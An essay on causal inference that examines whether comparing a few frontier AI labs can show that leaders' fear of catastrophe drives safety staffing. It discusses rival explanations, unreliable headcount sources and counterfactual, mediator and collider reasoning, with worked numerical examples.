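# Why comparing a few AI labs cannot show that leaders' beliefs determine safety staffing, and what process tracing can add

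## The comparison between labs and its rival explanations

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Each frontier lab employs some people whose main job is to reduce harm from its models. A lab's safety share is the fraction of its staff who do this work, under a stated definition. The leaders of some frontier labs say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Their labs seem to have larger safety teams than labs whose leaders say little about such risks. One possible explanation is that the leaders' fear produced the larger teams.

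The comparison usually covers five or six companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its models inside a social media and advertising business. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, started xAI in 2023. Some comparisons add the French start-up Mistral or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

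People mostly draw the inference informally, in commentary, by comparing what a leader says with a rough headcount. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to criticize the labs, estimating that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Her complaint is about low staffing across the companies, but the inference depends on the difference between them, and a lab with a tiny safety share could still have a larger one than its competitors. Safety staff are hard to count and leaders' beliefs are hard to establish, but we can assume for now that the difference is real.

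The claim that a leader's fear caused a lab to have a large safety team implies that the same lab would have had a smaller team under a leader without that fear. This unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual. Meta cannot serve as the counterfactual for OpenAI, because the two companies differ in more than their chief executives. They also differ in age, ownership and how they make money, and any of these might influence both the choice of leader and the size of the safety team.

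A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose a donor funds only labs that hire safety researchers, and also insists on a chief executive who takes catastrophe seriously. The labs it funds will have both a worried leader and a large safety team, so the two will appear together when labs are compared, although neither caused the other.

A table of that sort holds evidence across cases, with a measurement or two for each of several labs. It can show that worried leaders and large safety teams go together. Evidence within a case is a series of many observations of a single lab over time, such as who wrote its founding documents, when money arrived and on what terms, and who hired the first safety researchers. A researcher can use it to find out which came first, the worried leaders or the large team, and who made the decision, though only for that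 lab.

### Five explanations of one pattern

At least five causal chains would produce worried leaders and large safety teams in the same companies. They differ in what would happen to the share of staff working on safety if only the leader changed.

| Explanation | Causal chain | Safety share if only the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-driven allocation | The leader fears catastrophe and therefore assigns more staff to safety | Moves toward what the new leader thinks the danger warrants |
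| Funder selection | Investors or donors want safety work, and choose labs with large safety teams or impose such teams | Stays, while the same funders keep paying |
| Staff selection | Safety-minded people join and stay at some labs, and avoid or leave others | Stays, unless the old leader was the attraction |
| Reverse causation | Safety staff persuade the leader, or change what the leader says | Stays, and the new leader starts to give the same warnings |
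| Common origin | One founding circle shares the worry and supplies the leader, the early money and the first recruits | Stays, while the circle's money and people remain |

The exception under staff selection weakens the whole scheme. If researchers join a lab because its chief executive warns of catastrophe, then replacing the chief executive would shrink the team even if no leader ever allocated staff to safety. The researchers would be responding to professed belief, meaning what the leader says about catastrophic risk, so a leader who gave the same speeches without believing them would attract the same people. A smaller team after a change of leader is therefore weaker support for belief-driven allocation than it looks. The explanations can also hold at the same time, as when a founder hires safety staff out of fear while an investor asks for them and researchers are eager to apply.

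Anyone who wants labs to employ more safety staff has a practical reason to care which causal chain most affects staffing. Under belief-driven allocation, the board's choice of chief executive matters most, and persuading the current one is worth the time. Under funder selection, the terms of an investment matter more than the chief executive who accepts it. If staff selection dominates, the outcome depends on where a few hundred or a few thousand researchers choose to work, and one lab may gain safety staff only by drawing them from another, leaving the industry with no more than before. Under reverse causation, early safety hires would matter more than they seem to, since they would go on to change the leader's beliefs, or at least the leader's public statements. A common origin leaves the least to do at existing labs, because they have already been founded, but it would be a reason to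 care about who founds and finances the next one.

### Leaders, founders and their successors

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of how plausible each chain is. The concept of belief-driven allocation comes from upper-echelons theory, which Hambrick and Mason (1984) developed in *Upper Echelons* from earlier work on the characteristics of top managers. They proposed that managers' backgrounds partially predict an organisation's strategic choices and performance. According to the reference entry *Upper Echelons Theory*, managers' values and habits of thought affect how they interpret a situation, and their decisions follow from that interpretation. Hambrick and Mason offered propositions for others to test and had no sample, so their paper supports belief-driven allocation as a hypothesis but does not show that it happens.

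Better evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley that began in 1994. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports on its first 100 firms. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started with an organisational model or blueprint, and about two thirds could describe one. The researchers sorted the answers into four types. "Star" founders meant to recruit elite talent and leave it alone, "engineering" founders meant to assemble skilled teams around hard technical problems, "commitment" founders wanted something like a family, and "factory" founders offered pay for closely supervised work. The founder's blueprint was associated with the firm's later practice. After allowing for industry, size and age, the researchers found significant differences by blueprint in how soon firms adopted 18 of 25 personnel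 policies and documents, which ranged from orientation programmes to profit sharing.

One outcome in that study, the appointment of a full-time human resources manager, is quite similar to the staffing of a safety team. Such a manager costs money and makes no product, and some founders consider the role unnecessary. One firm made a human resources manager its fourth hire. At another, the founder and his assistant did the work themselves until the firm had more than 300 employees. That firm appointed a manager only after it had failed to comply with equal-employment rules and a large government contract was at stake. Anyone who later counted its personnel staff and credited the founder's convictions would have got the cause wrong. Across the sample, firms with star, engineering or commitment founders appointed their first manager at no less than eight times the rate of firms with factory founders.

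When Baron and colleagues added the founder's intended business strategy to the model, the estimated rates fell to between about 2.3 and 3.1 times the factory rate and were no longer statistically significant. Founders who planned to compete on technology also tended to hold particular views about employees, and 67 appointments were too few to separate the two effects. Strategy might be a confounder, or it might be a step through which the founder's outlook worked, in which case controlling for it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. They nevertheless wrote of a strong independent effect of the blueprint, a claim that their model without strategy supports much better than their model with it. Six labs are also too few to settle whether leaders' beliefs have an effect independent of strategy.

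The project also covered the replacement of leaders. Baron and colleagues cited an analysis by Burton in which the founder's model predicted a firm's practices in 1994 better than the model of the chief executive then in office. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) later compared the effects of replacing a founder–chief executive with an outsider and of altering the founder's blueprint. In a summary written for Stanford, Rigoglioso (2007) reported that firms that altered the blueprint were three times as likely to fail, while a new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate.

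So a firm can change its leader and keep its founder's way of running things. At an AI lab, a founder's fear of catastrophe might strongly affect safety staffing in the first years, when there are no teams yet and every hire is a choice, while a successor's lack of fear might then have little effect. A comparison that records only current chief executives' beliefs would miss this difference. The analogy is limited because a blueprint for employment is a plan about staff, whereas a fear of catastrophe is a belief about the product, and it could lead a founder to hire safety researchers, lobby governments or do neither.

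### Funders

Investors also influence how young companies are run. Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture capital and the professionalization of start-up firms*, used hand-collected data on Silicon Valley start-ups and found that venture capital was associated with more professional human resource policies, stock option plans and the hiring of a marketing vice-president. Firms with venture capital were also more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and did so faster. An investor who influences both who leads a firm and whom it hires is a confounder. Rigoglioso mentions interviews in which founders and chief executives described investors pressing firms to tighten control over employees, particularly when money was short. By these accounts, the investors wanted to cut costs, so funders may explain a small safety team as easily as a large one.

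Burton (2001) reports a contrary result in *The Company They Keep*, which used the enlarged Stanford sample of 173 firms to study why founders adopt particular employment models. She expected firms with venture capitalists among their important partners to stay closer to their industry's usual model. In simple two-way comparisons, venture capital was associated with particular employment models, but the link was not significant once she accounted for strategy and the founding team's background. The test lost 54 firms to missing data, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also concerned founders' initial ideas, and an investor who left those alone might still influence hiring two years later.

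### Staff who choose, and staff who leave

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the standard account of staff selection in 1987, which he called the attraction-selection-attrition model. People seek out organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who fit, and those who fit badly leave, so the staff become more and more alike. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) tested this on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations in *Personality and organizations*. They found that managers' personalities differed by organisation, even within the same industry. Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005), in *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, studied chief executives and 467 employees in 32 organisations. They found that employees of the same organisation resembled one another in personality and values, and reported initial support for the idea that employees also resemble their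 leader.

The comparison of AI labs starts from a resemblance between leaders and staff, which does not show who chose whom. Attempts to observe the separate stages of Schneider's model have had little success. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) measured 14 psychological needs in students near graduation. They then showed the students filmed job interviews with two companies, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and had them accept an offer from one of the two. The students who chose different companies differed only in their need for achievement. On the attrition stage, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no support for the idea that departures make a workforce more alike.

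A student choosing between two imaginary employers has little at stake, however, and a researcher who thinks a company may help to end the world has a much stronger reason to stay away. In the discussion under a forum essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a commenter writing as an OpenAI employee guessed that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. The same commenter thought leaders would find it very hard to make employees believe anything in particular. If true, this counts against the idea that worried leaders persuade their staff to worry too, but it is one person's impression of one lab. Another participant replied that if safety-minded people stay away and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out, which would suggest that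 the leadership's conduct helps explain the staff's choices.

The Stanford project supports such a link between leaders and departures. Baron, Hannan and Burton, in *Labor pains*, found that turnover rose when leaders changed a firm's employment model, apparently most among the most senior employees. Early staff also seem to matter apart from the founder's ideas. Baron et al. (1999), in *Building the iron cage*, found that firms with a higher proportion of women in their first year later became less bureaucratic than otherwise similar firms, and that the founder's model had a separate effect. A safety team that shrinks after a change of leader may thus have had its budget cut, or its longtime staff may have resigned. Headcount falls in both cases, so researchers would need dated records of budgets and resignations to tell them apart.

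### Reverse causation and common origin

In the Stanford project, Baron and colleagues worried about reverse causation in their own interviews. A founder trying to recall the original blueprint might unconsciously infer it from the firm's present practices, so that the practices shaped the professed blueprint. This concern was partly eased because different people described the practices and the blueprint in 82% of the firms, and because the association was no stronger in older firms, where recollections had had more time to change. Statements by AI lab leaders raise the same doubt, since a lab's safety staff might shape what its leader says about risk. Checking dates can help, because safety staff cannot have shaped a warning that a founder published before the lab had any.

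The nearest precedent for the common-origin explanation is a small finding about founders' friends and relatives. Baron and colleagues reported that five sixths of firms created with a founder's family or friends as key partners adopted the family-like commitment model, compared with fewer than 30% of all firms. The family and friends helped start the company and, it seems, also provided the pattern for running it. Burton later used a narrower definition of the commitment model and found it in three of the six firms with such partners, compared with 12 of 112 firms overall. The difference was in the same direction, but it rests on six firms, about as many as in the usual comparison of frontier labs.

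## How leaders' beliefs and safety staff are measured

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have declined to publish the numbers needed to calculate what share of their staff work on safety. Outsiders have instead estimated safety staffing from surveys, web searches, publication counts and job advertisements, but their results differ even on which lab has the most safety staff. Leaders' beliefs are no easier to measure, because outsiders can observe only what leaders say and do. The errors in both measures matter more because they differ between labs, depending on what a lab sells, how secretive it is and how it wants to be seen.

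### What the labs report

The most direct evidence on safety staffing comes from the survey behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies twice a year. The survey asked each company to name any team that worked mainly on technical safety research and to give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers. The question was well designed because companies had to count each person only once, by primary team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions, from longer-term research, such as studying how a model works internally.

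Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind, although it answered other questions in the same part of the survey. The remaining four companies in the index, including xAI and Mistral, did not return the survey.

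Earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are not much better. Only three companies responded for the summer 2025 edition. xAI reported three people who combined longer-term research with improvements to its models, and one who worked on product safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, said this was confidential, and OpenAI described its teams in a sentence. Five companies responded for the winter 2025 edition. Z.ai gave a figure of 20 to 30, OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without numbers, and the table shows no answer from xAI or Google DeepMind.

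Z.ai counted different teams in its two safety staff figures, so the apparent drop of half or more in about seven months does not necessarily mean that anyone left. The winter figure covered three teams, including the post-training team, which refines a model's behaviour after its initial training. Much of that work makes the model more useful rather than safer. The following summer's figure, "10+", covered only the Safety Center. It is also a lower bound, so it does not strictly contradict the earlier figure.

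Across the three editions, only xAI and Z.ai gave a number, and neither figure was above 30. The labs with the best-known safety teams gave none. A researcher who relied on the labs' own figures would therefore have data only from the low end of the comparison.

### Counts from outside

When the labs refused to give Olson their staffing figures, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. According to her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

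The firm deliberately counted generously. It considered people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The estimate could be too high because some of these people may not be employees, or too low because it misses employees with no informative public profile. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but would not supply better ones. Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. That description is close to the definition of safety staff used to calculate a safety share, so Anthropic could presumably have given the number.

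Olson published no separate figures for the other three labs. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on her column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, but gives no source for either number. If both came from the Glass.ai count, about 50 of the 373 people would be at Google DeepMind.

A tally posted on an online forum in 2025 gives much lower figures: 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. These estimates can be badly wrong for a single organisation. A member of one university group replied that the group had about 18 technical safety staff, while the tally listed 10.

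| Lab | Survey, July 2025 | Survey, December 2025 | Survey, July 2026 | Forum tally, 2025 | Web search, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number | 15 | About 200 (second-hand) |
| Anthropic | Did not respond | No number | No number | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | Did not respond | No answer shown | No answer shown | 30 | No separate figure |
| Meta | Did not respond | Did not respond | No number | 5 | Not covered |
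| xAI | 4 | No answer shown | Did not respond | Not listed | 2 or 3 (second-hand) |
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30 | 10+ | Not listed | Not covered |

Most of the gap between the last two columns probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. The forum tally covers technical research, and a separate list adds ten governance staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Glass.ai also looked for people who keep AI tools secure or prevent them from harming users' mental health. The labs must have hired some people in the roughly six months between the counts, but hardly enough to explain a thirteenfold difference at OpenAI.

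The wider definition raises some labs' figures proportionally more than others. Anthropic's is about three times as high as in the forum tally, and Google DeepMind's, if the subtraction is right, is less than twice as high. OpenAI moves from third place to first. One likely reason is that a company with a mass-market chatbot needs many people to deal with abuse and with users in distress. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part. A chief executive unconcerned about human extinction would still have a reason to hire staff to prevent such deaths. To test whether leaders' beliefs determine safety staffing, a researcher would do better to count only people working on catastrophic risks, which would exclude many of the people Glass.ai counted.

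### Publications as a substitute

Research output is easier to observe than staff. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He had a Google language model use each title to estimate the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

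The results did not match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank it equal with OpenAI. He was fairly cautious about this because even the 90% confidence intervals for different companies overlapped or nearly did, and he thought Anthropic's product teams might have started to publish more.

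Readers raised more serious objections in the comments. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so his count left out posts he wanted to include. Finke agreed that he would have to add them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that blog over the years, that shift alone could explain the downward trend.

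Another commenter argued that labs rarely publish research that makes their leading models more capable, though many still publish their safety work. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to appear after a delay of perhaps six months, and the commenter disagreed. If the commenter is right, publications exaggerate the safety share at every lab, especially the most secretive one. A lab could also raise its apparent safety share by publishing less about capabilities, which might explain OpenAI's rise. Google DeepMind's publications have the opposite bias, because they include a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, all of which counts as non-safety research. Finke still thought its index was a better guide to how researchers spend their time than the other two companies' blogs, because a paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page.

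### Job advertisements and the size of the whole staff

Job postings also give some evidence about staffing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The analysis has no separate figure for safety research, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's higher research share reflects more hiring for safety.

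Even an advertisement clearly for a safety job would be weak evidence of how large the team is now. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement may produce ten hires, one or none. A lab that replaces departing safety researchers will also advertise more safety jobs than a lab whose researchers stay, even if its team is no larger.

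The job data are more useful for deciding whom to include in the total staff. Google's existing sales organisation distributes Google DeepMind's Gemini models, while Anthropic has to employ its own salespeople. Suppose two labs each have 100 safety staff and 900 researchers and engineers, and one also employs 400 salespeople. The safety share is about 7% at the lab with salespeople and 10% at the other, although their technical staff are identical. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, work that other labs tend to give to contractors, and this would also lower its safety share. Comparing only technical staff would remove much of the distortion, but nobody has published those totals for all the labs.

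### What leaders say

Leaders' professed beliefs are at least public, in the form of statements, signed letters and estimates of the probability of disaster, but none of these measures separates the labs very well. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because a signature records only yes or no, it does not show whether one leader was more concerned than another.

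A missing signature is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's index records whether companies endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on building AI far more capable than humans until certain conditions were met. A leader might fear such systems but refuse to sign because they think a ban is unworkable.

The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown in AI research. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' calls for restraint were heavily conditional and would apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together. A leader gives up very little by making such statements.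 They also do not match the differences in staffing, since xAI's handful of safety staff and OpenAI's much larger team both work under leaders who have called for a slowdown. Older statements may still distinguish these leaders, so a useful measure would have to record when each one began to warn of catastrophe and in what terms.

Probability estimates look more exact than they are. Suppose one chief executive gives a 25% chance that AI will turn out very badly, and another gives a 15% chance that it will kill everyone. The second may well be more worried, because the first figure could include mass unemployment or dictatorship. The two may also have different periods in mind, or one may be assuming that nobody slows AI development. To compare their answers, a researcher would need to ask both the same question at about the same time.

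### Professed and sincere belief

Belief-driven allocation depends on what leaders sincerely believe, which may differ from what they say. They may exaggerate their worry to people who care about safety and play it down to investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale drew different responses from different readers. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The Irish Times highlighted the founders' warning that their models had become better at circumventing the systems meant to control them. A company selling shares has reason to disclose risks that could later lead to lawsuits, and also to sound like a normal business, so the prospectus is poor evidence of what its founders privately believe.

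Some critics think leaders' warnings are marketing, or are meant to win regulations that would protect their companies from competitors. Mowshowitz disputes this in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, citing interviews about existential risk that Palisade Research, a safety organisation, conducted with current and former lab employees. He writes that most such interviews are with former employees because labs discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let its most frightened employees talk.

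This is a reasonable point against a company-wide campaign of alarm. But a company might want the publicity from its chief executive's warnings and still want to control who gives them, as companies do with many other subjects. The argument also concerns company policy, which is only indirect evidence of what a particular leader believes. If most of the employees willing to talk have already left, interviews give a biased picture of what the remaining staff think.

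Companies' conduct might seem a better test of leaders' beliefs than the leaders' words. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable proxy for safety practice. The institute's report from the previous winter noted that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai were speaking more explicitly about existential risks, but that quantitative safety plans had not followed. This earlier finding is more relevant here because it concerns professed fear rather than reassurance. Neither finding covered staffing, however, so professed fear could still predict the size of safety teams even if it does not predict the quality of safety plans.

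Anthropic was absent from the 2026 list, but it has faced a similar charge. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises the company for quietly circulating a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run. He says a stop order under the draft would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A leader might propose such a law because they had no real fear of catastrophe, or because they feared it but distrusted the government more than the company.

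If a researcher takes a large safety team as proof that the leader is sincere about safety, and then cites that sincerity to explain the large team, the argument is circular. Evidence of a leader's beliefs therefore has to come from something other than staffing.

### Labelling bias

Some labs use safety to market themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company" and promises products that "put safety at the frontier". Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), presents the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A reputation for safety may win customers, and it also helps with recruitment. Wiblin argues that companies worry about losing talent if their staff decide that they are "the bad guys". A lab with such a reputation has the same reason to talk about catastrophe in public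 and to call more of its jobs safety jobs.

Two hypothetical labs have 1,000 employees each. At both, 30 people study how humans might lose control of AI systems, and 70 build filters, investigate abuse and protect the models from theft. The first lab markets itself as safety-focused and puts all 100 in a safety department. The second puts only the 30 researchers there and divides the rest between "security" and "product integrity". Someone who counts safety staff by job title will find a share of 10% at the first lab and 3% at the second. If the first lab's leader also gives speeches about catastrophe because they suit the brand, professed worry will appear to be linked to safety staffing, even though the two labs do the same work and their leaders may privately believe the same things.

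This can be stated more exactly. The measured safety share equals the true share plus a labelling error, so the covariance between professed belief and the measured share (the extent to which the two rise and fall together) has two parts:

Cov(professed belief, measured share) = Cov(professed belief, true share) + Cov(professed belief, labelling error)

If labelling errors are random, the last term is zero on average, and the errors only make a real relationship harder to see. If a safety brand leads to more of both the speeches and the labels, the last term is positive. The measured relationship can then be positive even when the true one is zero, and adding more labs with the same bias would not correct the error.

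Outsiders can introduce a similar bias when they label jobs themselves. The forum essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety" on its job board. According to the essay, some of these jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support. Its author thinks safety advisers should not support these labs at all, and so probably had a narrow idea of which jobs deserve the label. Even so, a count of the listings would reflect the job board's opinion of the labs as well as the labs' recruitment.

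A strong safety culture could also have the opposite effect, causing a search by job title to undercount safety staff. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". If so, many people there may do safety work under ordinary engineering titles. The claim is convenient for Anthropic, since no outsider can check it and it could justify almost any number. To find out whether such a lab labels too many or too few jobs as safety, someone would have to classify employees at every lab by what they do, using internal records that the labs have so far kept private.

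## The missing counterfactual

Suppose every lab opened its personnel files and every leader gave an honest account of their beliefs. Half of the numbers needed to measure the effect of belief would still be missing. In any given year a lab has two possible safety shares, one under a leader who fears an AI catastrophe and one under a leader who does not, and only one of the two ever comes about. Statisticians call them potential outcomes. The effect of the leader's belief on a single lab is the difference between them:

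Effect at one lab = safety share under a worried leader − safety share under an unworried leader

Suppose a lab with a worried leader has a safety share of 12%. If the share would have been 4% under an unworried leader, the worry added 8 percentage points. If it would have been 12% anyway, the worry added nothing, and if it would have been 15%, the worry lowered the share by 3 points. The lab's records fit all three possibilities equally well. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes estimating the unseen outcome as the great challenge of policy evaluation.

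*Process Tracing with Causal Models*, a textbook chapter on studying single cases, works through a version of this problem in which every answer is yes or no. Applied to AI labs, the case would be a lab with a worried leader and a large safety team. The leader's worry may have produced the team, or the lab may have had a large team under any leader. The chapter's illustrative probabilities, set before anyone looks at the case, are 20% for the first possibility and 10% for the second. Observing the worried leader and the large team rules out everything else, so the probability that the worry made the difference becomes 20 out of 30, or two thirds. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, it would be one third. How likely the researcher finds each remaining possibility therefore depends entirely on what they assumed beforehand.

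The definition must also specify what else changes with the belief. An unworried leader could be the same person, persuaded that the danger is small, or a different person. A replacement would bring different skills, friends and investors, any of which could alter the safety team. Belief-driven allocation is a claim about the effect of the belief, but most of the evidence we could collect comes from cases where one leader replaced another. The definition should also specify when the belief changes, because the Stanford studies of start-ups suggest that a founder's plans can persist after the founder leaves.

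### Total and direct effects

A leader who warns of catastrophe may attract donors who want safety work and researchers who want to do it. Whether to count their influence on staffing as part of the leader's effect depends on the research question. Their influence is part of the total effect of the leader's belief, but not of the direct effect, which is how much staffing would change if the leader's belief changed while the donors and researchers stayed the same.

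Suppose a lab's safety share would be 12% under a worried leader and 4% under an unworried one, with each leader attracting different funders and applicants. The total effect is 8 points. Suppose also that the share would be 7% if the worried leader had the funders and applicants that the unworried leader attracts. The direct effect is then 3 points, and the other 5 come from the funders and applicants that the worried leader attracts.

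The direct effect can take more than one value for the same lab. If an unworried leader with the worried leader's funders and applicants would have a share of 10%, the direct effect under those conditions is only 2 percentage points. A researcher who reports a direct effect therefore has to say at what level they held selection fixed. They can't hold the size of the safety team fixed, because that is the outcome. They have to fix who is willing to work at the lab and leave the leader free to decide how many of them to hire.

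Belief-driven allocation is closer to the direct effect. A board choosing a chief executive would care more about the total effect, because hiring a leader also brings in that leader's admirers. Two people studying the same lab could therefore give different but correct answers about how much its leader's beliefs matter, if one means the total effect and the other means the direct effect.

### Funding as confounder or mediator

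The table describes 20 invented labs. Each has exactly the safety share that its funders want, whatever its leader thinks.

| | Worried leader | Unworried leader |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by safety-minded donors | 8 labs, 12% each | 2 labs, 12% each |
| Funded by others | 2 labs, 2% each | 8 labs, 2% each |
| Average safety share | 10% | 4% |

On average, the share of staff working on safety is 6 points higher at labs with worried leaders. Suppose the donors came first, set the size of the safety team and insisted on a worried chief executive at most of the labs they funded. Funding is then a confounder, and the researcher must adjust for it by comparing labs with the same kind of funding. The share is 12% at donor-funded labs and 2% at the others, whichever kind of leader they have. The adjusted difference is therefore zero, which is correct because the leaders' beliefs had no effect in this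 example.

Suppose instead that the leaders were in place before the donors, and that worried and unworried leaders ran otherwise similar labs. Donors then funded eight of the ten worried leaders and two of the ten unworried ones. Funding is now a mediator, a step through which the belief produces its effect. Worry raises a leader's chance of attracting donors from 20% to 80%, and donors raise the safety share by 10 points, so the total effect of worry is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. A researcher who adjusted for funding would again get zero, which is the correct direct effect but misses the total effect.

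Both explanations fit the same numbers, so no calculation from those numbers can show which is true. Dated records might, if they show whether the donors arrived before or after the leader and who set the terms of the funding. Even with such records, funding can be both a mediator and a confounder at one lab. A donor attracted by a founder's warnings might later join the board and help choose the founder's successor. The donor's money would then be a mediator of the founder's effect and a confounder of the successor's.

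Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce bias. If a lab with an unworried leader won safety-minded donors anyway, something else must have attracted them, perhaps that its founders knew many safety researchers. Those contacts would also make it easier to hire safety staff. Among donor-funded labs, the researcher would then be comparing worried leaders with unusually well-connected ones, and might conclude that worry has no direct effect, or even a negative one, when its direct effect is positive.

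### The labs that never appear

The comparison leaves out companies that tried to become frontier labs but never got enough money and talent. This matters if a leader's fear of catastrophe helps a company survive, for example by attracting donors, as well as committed researchers who would not work for an ordinary start-up.

In a hypothetical set of 100 start-ups, 50 have commercial capital and 50 do not, and half of the leaders in each group are worried. The two traits are therefore unrelated at the start. A company can survive if it has commercial capital or a worried leader, who attracts donors and recruits. The 25 companies with neither run out of money.

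| | With commercial capital | Without commercial capital |
|---|---|---|
| Worried leader | 25 start, 25 survive | 25 start, 25 survive |
| Unworried leader | 25 start, 25 survive | 25 start, none survive |
| Worried leaders among survivors | 50% | 100% |

Among the 75 survivors, all the companies without commercial capital had worried leaders, compared with half of those with it. The two traits look related because both influence survival, which makes survival a collider, and these companies were chosen by whether they survived. Someone who studied only the survivors might wrongly conclude that investors dislike worried leaders, or that investors' money makes leaders complacent.

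The same failures can make leaders' worry appear to affect staffing when it doesn't. Suppose investors push companies to hire salespeople, so that every company with commercial capital has a safety share of 2% and every company without it has 8%, regardless of how worried its leader is. Among the original 100 companies, those with worried leaders and those with unworried leaders both average 5%. The 50 companies with worried leaders all survive, so their average is still 5%. The only surviving companies with unworried leaders are the 25 with commercial capital, where the share is 2%. The loss of the other 25 companies creates the 3-point difference between the two groups.

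The bias could also go the other way. If commercial capital paid for large safety teams, so that the 2% and the 8% changed places, unworried leaders would seem to run the safer labs. In either case, a researcher could remove the false difference by comparing only the survivors that had commercial capital. The other survivors all have worried leaders, so they can't be compared with each other. The researcher would also need to know which traits kept companies alive. If survival depended partly on unmeasured talent, adjusting for capital would leave some of the bias.

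### Bounds without assumptions

A researcher can ask what a comparison of labs shows without assuming anything about why some have worried leaders. Suppose that any lab's safety share could only be between 0% and 30%. Three labs with worried leaders average 12% and three with unworried leaders average 2%, a simple difference of 10 percentage points.

At the three labs with worried leaders, the researcher has seen the share under worry, an average of 12%. Their average under unworried leaders could be anything from 0 to 30%. The average effect at these labs is therefore at least 12 − 30 = −18 points and at most 12 − 0 = +12 points. At the other three labs the researcher has seen the share without worry, 2%, and the missing average is the one under worried leaders. Their average effect is at least 0 − 2 = −2 points and at most 30 − 2 = +28 points. Each group is half of the sample, so the bounds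 for all six labs are:

Lowest average effect = (−18 − 2) / 2 = −10 points

Highest average effect = (12 + 28) / 2 = +20 points

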